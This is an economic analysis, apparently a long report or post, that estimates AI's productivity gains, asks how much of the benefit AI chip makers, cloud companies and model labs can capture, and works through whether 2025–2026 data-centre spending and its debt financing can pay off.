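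Larger savings on the same tasks would not have changed Acemoglu's forecast much. Even if AI had cut labour costs on those tasks to zero, his formula would have given a productivity gain of only 2.5% over ten years. Better models matter mainly because they can do more kinds of work and make more of that work worth automating.

Other inputs are less out of date. Labour's share of costs has barely moved, and AI still does little for builders or cleaners. Adoption is also slow compared with progress in the models. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up 14% of work, but that people used it only about 10% of the time they did those tasks. The share of companies using AI is higher, but they typically use it for few tasks.

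Together these figures imply that people were using AI for 1.4% of the economy's work, less than a third of the 4.6% in Acemoglu's forecast. If AI makes that work about 40% more productive, the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.3% since 2024. A gain that small would be very hard to find in national statistics, which fits the weak evidence so far. But it is already almost half of what Acemoglu expected by 2034, so his forecast now looks too low.

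### The software channel

Software is the natural place to look first for large gains, and *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate channel through which AI affects the economy. Much of the gain depends on what happens after programmers write the code. With AI tools, the developers studied by Demirer and colleagues made 180% more commits but published only 30% more releases. For a rough calculation, suppose that making software accounts for 2% of US output. If the additional releases took no extra work, each release cost 23% less, and the gain to the economy is about 0.5%. If releases had risen as much as commits, the gain would be about 1.3%.

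Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. Using records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms, they compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' output of software rose by less. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

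Cheaper software could still greatly benefit the businesses that use it. For example, a hospital might finally replace its awkward scheduling system. That gain would add to the 0.5%, but would probably come later, once the hospital had reorganised.

### Anthropic's estimates

In November 2025 Anthropic estimated the time saved in 100,000 real conversations with Claude. Based on Claude's own estimates for each task, the average task would have taken a professional about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that time by around 80%. Anthropic then weighted the savings by the time workers in each occupation spend on such tasks and by their pay. This gave an estimate of an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, or 1.1 points of TFP growth.

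That estimate assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI within ten years, which is generous, and that the models never improve, which is far too cautious. It also leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation. Claude's own time estimates may also make the savings look larger than they were. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, its estimates tracked the true times only slightly less well than developers' estimates did, but they tended to be too high.

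Anthropic lowered its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026, according to *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) by BMO, a Canadian bank. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* explains that Anthropic did so to allow for tasks that Claude doesn't complete reliably. BMO points out that Anthropic has a vested interest in optimistic scenarios. BMO's own economists expect a gain closer to 0.1 points a year than 1.0, and the bank puts most private-sector forecasts between 0.1 and 0.3. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 points to TFP growth.

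Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine its assumptions, but it doesn't make the low forecasts right. Many of those forecasts rest on evidence from much weaker models.

### Three paths to 2030

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper Anthropic's own institute published, give three scenarios and attach no probabilities to them. In the middle one, which they call "substantial", AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030, people use it 40% of the time on those tasks, and it makes the work about 57% more productive. For gains this large, economists use natural logarithms, and 57% becomes 0.45. Labour's share of income is 0.6, so:

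TFP gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is about 3%. GDP, the total output of the economy, would be 8.3% higher than without AI, mostly because businesses would have 13.8% more capital. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital accounts for about 5.5 percentage points of the increase.

In the "modest" scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher in 2030. In the "extreme" scenario, GDP is 32% higher and growing 15% a year, and nearly a fifth of office and professional workers are unemployed. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports a 2030 US GDP of $36.3 trillion in the substantial scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one.

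The scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Korinek and colleagues assume that both the reach of AI and its use follow S-shaped curves, slow at first and then faster. Putting their substantial scenario through the formula year by year gives these TFP gains since 2024:

| Date | TFP gain |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% |
| Mid-2027 | 0.6% |
| Mid-2028 | 1.3% |
| Mid-2029 | 2.4% |
| Start of 2030 | 3.2% |

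The gain roughly doubles each year. But an economist in mid-2027 would be looking for an effect of about 0.3% over the previous twelve months, and statisticians can revise a single quarter's figure by that much. Investors who must decide in 2027 whether to sell will probably learn little from productivity figures, even if AI is on course to matter a great deal.

### The case for a long wait

Ming Lu, a senior advisory partner at the investment firm KKR, expects AI's productivity gains to take decades. In *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet* (Lu, 2026), he argues that investors are counting on the source of growth to shift by 2027, from spending on data centres to AI making the rest of the economy more efficient. He thinks this shift will come much later, because people widely adopted fifty years of digital inventions without matching productivity gains.

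Lu is probably right about 2027, because even the substantial scenario includes almost no gains by then. His history gives weaker support for a delay of decades, because he says too little about the productivity speed-up of 1995 to 2004, which came about twenty years after personal computers went on sale. Offices need less new equipment for AI than they did for personal computers, so a similar wait seems possible but not the most likely outcome.

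### Could AI speed up research?

The strongest argument that the gains will come soon is that AI can do research. It could help scientists find new drugs and materials, which would raise productivity in other industries. It could also help AI companies build better models, which would then do more of the next round of research.

Korinek and colleagues included the first effect and found it surprisingly small. In their model, society spends the same share of its income on research in any given year with or without AI. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, the research budget also grows by 5%, and TFP growth of 1% a year rises to at most 1.05%. New ideas also get harder to find as the easier ones run out. Even in the extreme scenario, the world's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

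They say this is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The omission matters because such feedback is central to the fast case. If AI researchers use AI to produce much better models, this would enter the formula as more tasks affected and larger savings on each. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* suggests that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario.

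The best evidence that this has begun is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's researchers hand many tasks to coding agents, and the company estimates how often the agents finish without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If AI companies can keep up roughly that pace, agents will soon do most of their routine research work.

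The results are very uneven, though. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for customers. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and they cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Research also requires someone to decide which questions are worth asking, and experiments need computing power however quickly an agent writes the code.

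An earlier OpenAI report, from September, raises the same doubt. It showed agents working many more hours, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown an equal rise in scientific output. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Coding agents also cost some researchers as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

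Faster research would also do little for national productivity if other businesses were slow to use the results. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half of the economy's tasks and people use it for those tasks 60% of the time, so the formula gives a TFP gain of about 14%. If people used the same AI only 20% of the time, as in the modest scenario, the gain would be less than 5%. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Korinek himself says that AI with amazing abilities will have no economic impact if nobody uses it.

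### The forecasts in dollars

The next table shows how much each forecast would add to yearly US output through TFP alone, assuming that output starts at $32 trillion a year and would grow by 2% a year after inflation without AI. Multiplying Anthropic's revised estimate for labour productivity by labour's share of 0.6 converts it into TFP. Lu gives no figure, so the slow case spreads Aghion and Bunel's total gain over 30 years.

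| Forecast | TFP gain a year (percentage points) | Horizon | Key assumption | Extra output in year 5 | Extra output in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 10 years | AI affects under 5% of the economy | $120 billion | $260 billion |
| CBO | 0.1 | 10 years | Gradual, limited effect | $180 billion | $390 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 | To 2030 | People use AI on 4% of work | $210 billion | $470 billion |
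| Slow case | 0.2 | 30 years | Large gains, very slow adoption | $390 billion | $870 billion |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.5 | To 2030 | People use AI on 12% of work | $910 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| Anthropic, revised | 0.6–0.7 | 10 years | Full adoption, some tasks fail | $1.1–1.3 trillion | $2.4–2.8 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 10 years | AI affects 30% of the economy | $1.2 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
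| Anthropic, original | 1.1 | 10 years | Full adoption, no better models | $2.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.1 | To 2030 | People use AI on 30% of work | $3.9 trillion | $9.1 trillion |

The figures spread each gain evenly over time, although most of it would probably come late. The scenarios from Korinek and colleagues end in 2030, so their last column extends the same average pace past that year, which their model does not predict. Extra capital would add to output in every row, but it would have to be paid for.

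Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of $260 billion in year ten, about a third of the $800 billion that the largest US cloud companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Only part of that gain would become profit for AI companies. In the slow case, AI adds $870 billion a year by year ten. With Aghion and Bunel's original timetable, the eventual gain is the same, but AI adds three times as much by then.

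## Who keeps the gains?

A technology can make a country much richer and still earn its makers very little. Suppose a company invents software that saves an accounting firm $1,000 a month. The software costs $80 a month to run and sells for $600 a month, so the company keeps $520 and the accounting firm keeps $400. Then a rival copies it, and the price falls to $100. The total benefit is still $920 a month, but now the accounting firm keeps $900 and the seller $20. Competition may then lead accounting firms to pass most of their $900 on to their clients.

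### Nordhaus's 2.2%

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared the effects of better technology on prices and on profits, counting only profits above the normal return for investing and taking risks. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, innovators kept about 7% of the benefit in the first year. Their extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the innovations and better products appeared.

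Because the innovator's share shrinks every year, its share of the total benefit is much smaller than its share in the first year. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and only 75 cents in the eleventh. Discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's income is worth about $26 today and the whole benefit about $1,211, so the innovator's share is 2.2%.

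Nordhaus applied these estimates to the dot-com boom. Technology companies' market value rose by roughly $6 trillion from 1995 to 2000. He calculated that a large speed-up in their productivity could justify such a rise if they kept 90% of the benefit. If they kept the share he had estimated, the same speed-up would justify a rise of only $400 billion, a fifteenth as much.

The same sum for AI is:

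extra profit = size of the economy × productivity gain × capture share

In a $30 trillion economy, a gain of 1% is worth $300 billion a year. The table also shows the rough estimate of AI's gain up to mid-2026 and the gain for 2030 in the "substantial" scenario from Korinek and colleagues:

| Productivity gain | Worth a year | Makers keep 2.2% | Makers keep 10% | Makers keep 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
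| 0.3% (by mid-2026) | $90 billion | $2 billion | $9 billion | $27 billion |
| 1% | $300 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 billion | $90 billion |
| 3.2% (start of 2030) | $960 billion | $21 billion | $96 billion | $288 billion |

A makers' share of 30% with a 1% gain is worth more to investors than a share of 2.2% with a gain of 10%.

### Does an average apply to AI?

Nordhaus's figure covers almost the whole economy, and industries differ widely in how much of the benefit they keep. Weather forecasters share their methods publicly and keep almost none, while drug companies have strong patents and can keep a lot. A handful of companies make the leading AI models, and one company dominates AI chips, so the AI industry may well keep more than average. Nordhaus's data also end in 2001, before Google and Facebook became highly profitable.

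Nordhaus himself suspected that technology companies kept a smaller share of their gains than average, because new firms could enter easily and information is cheap to copy. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found significant stock-market responses to AI patents over 30 years, so investors evidently expect inventors to keep some of the gains, though they expected that in 1999 too.

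Even a 30% share would be extraordinary. To keep that much, at the same 9% discount rate, AI companies would have to capture half of the benefit in the first year and then lose only 6% of that profit a year.

A low capture share doesn't ruin every investor, because Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profit above a normal return. If a data centre costs $10 billion and earns a normal return, it adds nothing to the 2.2%, yet its owners may be satisfied. The capture share matters most to people who paid far more for a company than its assets cost to build. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors who buy at that price are largely betting on profit above a normal return.

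### Chips

Chip makers have earned most of the visible profit so far. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of its $115.8 billion in revenue. At that pace it would earn $310 billion in a year, more than three times the table's estimate of what AI has added to American output. Nvidia also sells abroad, but much of its profit comes from customers who are spending before they see the gains they hope for.

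Nvidia's competitors need years to design a comparable chip, and programmers already know Nvidia's software. Nvidia has also reserved a lot of manufacturing capacity. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments make it harder for rivals to get chips made, but they would become a burden if orders for Nvidia's chips fell.

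The main threat comes from Nvidia's customers. The largest cloud companies accounted for 56% of its data-centre sales, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to slip from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, which is still very high. Scarcity also benefits other suppliers, and Carollo and colleagues note that memory-chip prices have climbed.

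### Cloud companies

Cloud companies can earn money from AI laboratories that are losing it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it took in as revenue. Much of that money wasn't profit for Microsoft, since chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost.

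Long contracts provide some protection. Anthropic has signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel 70% of them by value (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But that protection depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. Anthropic has also started buying some chips itself and having other companies run them, which leaves cloud companies less to charge for.

Competition among clouds is growing too. Nvidia's sales to a group that includes smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses rose 195% in a year, while its sales to the largest clouds rose about 70%. Clouds can all charge high prices while computing power is scarce, but that will be harder if it becomes plentiful, because they will be selling much the same service on much the same chips.

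### Models

Anthropic shows that an AI laboratory can make money. In late 2025 it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. By Tully's figures, its adjusted operating margin in the first half of the year was 10%. This margin excludes the shares it gives employees as pay, which are a real cost to the other shareholders.

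OpenAI is much further from profit. Its adjusted operating loss rose to about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). But the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, though. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

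Customers seem able to switch providers quickly. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter after it released new models and cut prices aggressively. Anthropic's grew by 45%, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models while OpenAI's were impressive. But Anthropic's adjusted margin was 11% in the third quarter, so competition had not yet reduced its profit.

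A given level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, even without price wars. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient each year. If competition passes that saving on to customers, a job that cost $9 costs $3 a year later and $1 the year after. A laboratory selling only that ability would need customers to buy three times as much each year to keep its revenue steady. Revenue has grown so far because people use far more AI and often pay extra for the newest models.

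Open-weight models add to the pressure. Their developers publish the trained model, so any company with enough computers can run it and sell access. A poll cited by Carollo and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI were using open models in March 2026. But open models have gained a lot of ground on services that let customers choose among many models. Heavy users of AI favour these services, so other customers may follow.

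An open model can hold prices down even if few people use it. Suppose a person charges $20 for a job. An open model costs $1 to use but fails one time in ten, and a person then redoes the work for $20, so the average cost is $3. A leading model fails only one time in fifty, so redoing its failed work adds an average of 40 cents per job. A customer will therefore pay up to $2.60 for the leading model. Without the open model, the limit would be $19.60. If the open model were available but each failure also caused $80 of damage, the limit would be $9. The leading laboratories can therefore charge the most for work where mistakes are expensive, as long as their models fail less often than open ones.

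### Applications and users

Application companies build AI models into products for particular jobs, such as searching legal documents or answering customer service calls. They may hold a client's records and know its procedures, which makes switching to another supplier inconvenient. But they buy their models from AI labs that increasingly sell finished products too, and cheap AI coding makes it easier for new rivals to copy their software.

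The AI tools on one Chinese shopping website, for example, leave most of the benefit with the merchants who use them. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies these tools, which the site built into the software merchants use to run their shops. The tools write product listings, make images, suggest suppliers and help with customer service. They are free for the first month and then cost 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

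Among merchants with yearly sales below 5 million yuan, the economists compared those who adopted the tools with similar merchants who did not. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders, and the smallest merchants had the largest percentage gains. For a merchant who sells 1 million yuan a year and makes 10% profit on extra sales, the tools would add about 51,600 yuan of profit for a yearly fee of 1,188 yuan, or 2.3% of the gain. That share is close to Nordhaus's figure only by coincidence, and for a merchant with a tenth of the sales it would be 23%. The website may also benefit in other ways, for example if busier merchants buy more advertising.

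A 50% increase is so large that some of it might reflect merchants adopting AI just as they were about to grow, although a second statistical method gave similar results. In the product categories where shoppers had the most trouble finding what they wanted, established merchants sold more and new ones entered, so adopters didn't simply take sales from other merchants. This growth is good for shoppers, but new competitors may eventually reduce merchants' profits.

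American evidence also suggests that some users gain, though unevenly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, cites JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. Regular AI users took in about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. A study of 2018 to 2024 by Tania Babina and others, cited by the Washington think tank ITIF, found that TFP growth over the six years was about 7.5 percentage points higher at firms whose share of AI workers grew unusually fast. The reason may simply be that well-run firms hired more AI workers.

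An analysis by the investment firm Apollo found AI revenue at technology suppliers but, so far, no comparable gains in productivity or profit margins at most other S&P 500 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI*. These figures would not include any savings that companies passed on to customers as lower prices.

### Could a few companies keep much more?

Building a leading model costs a great deal before anyone uses it, which favours large companies. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research and training, and half its revenue on running the model. With annual revenue of $40 billion it makes a profit of $10 billion, but with $10 billion it loses $5 billion. The smaller laboratory has to grow, find patient backers or leave the market. EconoFact therefore suggests that AI might produce a few big winners and many losers.

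Scarce computing power strengthens this argument. A laboratory with no spare computers can't serve the customers a price cut would attract, so it has little reason to cut prices. But whoever owns the scarce resource usually gets much of the extra profit. If chips are scarce, Nvidia gains more than a laboratory that rents them. Shortages also tend to attract new supply, as investors in fibre-optic cable learned in the dot-com era.

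Having few competitors doesn't guarantee high profits either. Two large laboratories with similar models and plenty of computing power could still undercut each other's prices. The best hope for a lasting lead is probably AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If one laboratory pulled far ahead this way, the copying that usually erodes an innovator's profit might be too slow to matter. But OpenAI is attempting the same thing, and if several laboratories succeed at about the same time, customers may get most of the benefit.

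AI makers will probably keep more than 2.2% of the gains as long as the leading models stay hard to copy. Anthropic's thin margin and OpenAI's losses don't support assuming anything near 30% for the industry.

### How internet companies learned to charge

Today's margins could be a poor guide to future profits, because some internet companies took years to find a good way to charge. Google let people search for free and sold advertising beside the results. Advertisers bid against one another to reach people searching for, say, car insurance, so they paid Google much of the profit they expected from a new customer. Facebook sold advertising based on what it knew about its users, who stayed because their friends were there. Microsoft kept charging businesses for software they used every day, and later moved many of them to subscriptions.

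AI companies could copy all of these methods, and subscriptions already bring in much of their revenue. But an extra search cost Google very little, while Anthropic spent about 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. AI companies also don't yet have a close equivalent to the networks of friends that kept people on Facebook, since a programmer can change models without anyone else having to switch.

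The later profits did little for most people who had bought internet shares at the peak. Google did not go public until 2004, and Facebook not until 2012. Microsoft was already large and very profitable in 1999, but its share price did not pass that year's high until 2016.

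## How much must AI earn, and by when?

The largest technology companies are spending on AI much faster than customers are paying for it. Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes a fifth company and gives a 2026 figure of as much as $828 billion. How much AI has to earn depends on the return investors require and on how long the equipment lasts, while the deadline depends mostly on where the money came from.

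### Spending and commitments

Big technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure by July 2026 (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). At the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to spend over $3 trillion more, with $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet's commitments alone exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

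The companies don't have to pay all of the $3 trillion soon, since some of the leases run for 30 years. Paying the $1.3 trillion in leases evenly over 20 years would come to $65 billion a year. The commitments also overlap with the spending plans. When a company receives chips it ordered last year, an old commitment becomes this year's capital spending, so adding the two totals would count those chips twice.

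Some of the money is not for AI. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and its data centres also run ordinary websites. The $3 trillion includes consumer gadgets at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Companies report these figures differently, so outsiders can't subtract the non-AI part exactly. If a quarter of the $740 billion were for other things, AI would have to earn a quarter less than the sums below suggest.

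### The break-even sum

Banks use a standard formula to set the payments on a mortgage, and it also works for a data centre:

yearly cash needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the amount spent, r is the required return and n is the number of years the asset stays useful. Owners who spend $740 billion and require a 10% return need about $195 billion a year if the assets last 5 years and $97 billion a year if they last 15.

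Cash here means what is left of customers' payments after wages, electricity and other running costs, but before the cost of buildings and equipment. If that is half of revenue, the 5-year case requires about $390 billion of revenue a year. The table gives the yearly cash required under other assumptions, and doubling any figure gives the revenue required.

| Required return | Assets last 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 15 years |
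|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $287 billion | $185 billion | $129 billion | $86 billion |
| 10% | $298 billion | $195 billion | $139 billion | $97 billion |
| 15% | $324 billion | $221 billion | $165 billion | $127 billion |

The amount AI must earn each year depends more on how long the assets last than on the required return. A data centre contains both short-lived and long-lived assets. If chips and other equipment make up 80% of the cost and last 5 years, and the rest lasts 15, the $740 billion investment must earn about $176 billion a year.

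The 50% margin is an assumption, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is not far off. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and keeping about 10. If its cloud suppliers spend a fifth of those 48 cents on electricity and staff, they have about 38 cents left. Together with Anthropic's 10 cents, that makes about 48 cents of each dollar available to pay for the equipment. OpenAI spends about twice its revenue, so it falls far short of this margin.

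The sum also covers only one year's spending. If the companies spent $740 billion every year on assets that last five years, they would eventually have five years' worth of equipment in use and need $976 billion of cash a year. At a 50% margin, that would require nearly $2 trillion of annual revenue, equal to about 6% of US output, though many customers would be abroad. Analysts expect spending to keep rising. In December 2025 they forecast that the five largest spenders would invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by the following summer they expected more than $1 trillion, according to the July issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

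### What customers pay now

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target. The report of the shortfall partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model only in November, so it can hardly explain two months of flat revenue. OpenAI pointed to faster-growing parts of the business, such as advertising and sales to companies.

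Annualised revenue is an unreliable measure. Forlini notes that companies may calculate it from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method. At an annualised $50 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have been about $4.2 billion in September. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, so July and August would have averaged $2.9 billion each. Either sales jumped by over 40% in September or the two figures measure different things.

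Anthropic's reported growth of 45% implies revenue of about $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion a year at that rate. That puts the two laboratories' combined revenue at very roughly $117 billion a year, though they account for sales through cloud partners differently.

Nvidia sold almost as much in a single quarter, $115.8 billion. Nvidia's sales are its customers' costs, so they aren't evidence that AI is paying off. Suppose a law firm pays an AI laboratory $100, the laboratory pays a cloud company $48 of that for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of the $48 on chips. The three suppliers report total sales of $178, but only $100 came from the law firm.

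Cloud companies' AI revenue has the same problem, because it includes payments from the laboratories. When a laboratory runs at a loss, some of those payments come from its investors rather than from AI users. Cloud sales to other businesses do count, as do the AI products that cloud companies sell themselves. Some returns never appear as AI revenue. Meta, for example, uses much of its computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so a better AI system may pay for itself through higher advertising sales.

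It would also be unfair to expect the 2026 spending to have paid off already, since many of the data centres it is paying for haven't opened. Today's customers mostly use equipment bought in earlier years. The $410 billion spent in 2025 requires about $216 billion of revenue a year, assuming a 10% return, a 5-year life and a 50% margin. The two laboratories' $117 billion is a little over half of that, before counting anyone else's AI sales. That is an impressive amount for a technology that few people had used four years earlier.

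The 2025 and 2026 spending together requires about $607 billion a year in revenue. If the laboratories had to provide it all, their revenue would have to grow about fivefold. That would take a little over two years if revenue doubled every year, four years at 50% annual growth and more than seven at 25%. At 50% growth, revenue would reach the required level when much of the equipment was near the end of its five-year life, and the owners would still have to make up several years of shortfall. OpenAI's two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but they matter because this calculation depends so much on fast growth.

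### How long do chips stay useful?

Company accounts spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year if its owner expects it to last six years, and $10,000 a year if three. The longer estimate raises reported profits now but does not bring in more cash. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most servers to five and a half years. The same month, Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast. Since two well-informed companies revised their estimates for similar equipment in opposite directions, the official lifetimes are best treated as educated guesses.

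Rents are better evidence because customers actually pay them. Renting an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, cost around $8 an hour that year and less than $3 in 2025. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so people will rent an old one only at a discount. A chip may therefore work for ten years without earning back its purchase price.

Falling rents make the early years more important. If a $30,000 chip earns the same amount every year for five years, its owner needs about $7,900 a year for a 10% return. If its earnings fall by 30% each year, the owner needs $13,400 in the first year for the same return, and two thirds of the chip's value to the owner comes in the first two years. With the same 30% annual decline, the $740 billion would have to earn $330 billion in its first year.

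More recent evidence suggests that chips may hold their value better than this. In July the Bank of England called the evidence on their lifetimes mixed, since shortages and demand for older chips pointed to longer lives, while rapid innovation and efficiency gains could shorten them. By October demand for AI computing exceeded supply, and prices for capacity were rising. Resale prices are harder to find, but in late 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said it had rented some used H100s to a new customer at about 95% of the original rent. CoreWeave had an interest in publicising a good example, but the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI chips are nearly worthless after two or three years.

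But old chips are valuable mainly while computing power is scarce. If the laboratories sell less than expected, they will rent fewer chips, and rents for older ones will probably fall the most. Those chips would then have a shorter useful life just when their owners most needed them to last.

Fibre-optic cable lasts longer than AI chips. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that much of the fibre from the dot-com years still carries traffic, because its owners could replace the electronics at each end and keep the glass (Frey (2025), in *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math*). In an AI data centre, the chips themselves wear out or go out of date. The buildings and power connections last longer, but they can become outdated too. Frey writes that a rack of servers for training AI needs about 120 kilowatts, up from 5 to 10 a decade earlier, and a building without enough power or cooling can't use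 the newest racks.

A delay costs investors more when assets have shorter lives. Suppose customers arrive two years late, and the assets earn nothing until then but keep ageing. Assets with a 5-year life then have three years to earn back $740 billion plus two years of missed returns, so the cash needed each year rises from $195 billion to $360 billion. For assets with a 15-year life, it rises from $97 billion to $126 billion.

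### Where the money comes from

A company that pays for data centres out of its own profits does not have to repay anyone by a set date. If the income from AI comes late, its shareholders get a poor return, but nobody can force the company into bankruptcy over it. Until recently the largest spenders paid for nearly everything this way. In 2026, however, free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their ordinary business. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. Companies can also raise money with no repayment date by selling new shares, as Alphabet did in the second quarter, when it raised just under $85 billion.

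Bonds must be repaid by a set date. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest spenders, which the Bank of England calls hyperscalers, were on course to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That was more than double the 2025 amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Investors have bought these bonds readily because most of the companies are very profitable and had little debt to begin with.

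Weaker borrowers often turn to private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or the public bond market. AI projects took 34% of private credit in 2025, up from 9% in 2024, according to an OECD estimate cited by the Bank of England. These lenders can negotiate terms to suit an unusual project, but it is harder for outsiders to see who has lent what to whom.

Much of this lending goes to companies that exist only to own a data centre. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, describes the usual arrangement. A group of investors sets up the company and puts in some of the money, and the company borrows the rest. A hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or a promise to buy computing capacity, and the company uses the rent to pay the interest on its debt.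 The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the payments.

For example, if a data centre costs $10 billion, the investors might put in $2 billion and borrow $8 billion. The hyperscaler can use the building without spending $10 billion up front, and most of the debt stays off its books. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because a long commitment to pay rent is much like a debt. Lenders are fairly safe if the lease lasts as long as the loan and the tenant stays financially healthy. If the lease ends first, they depend on a renewal, a new tenant or a guarantee.

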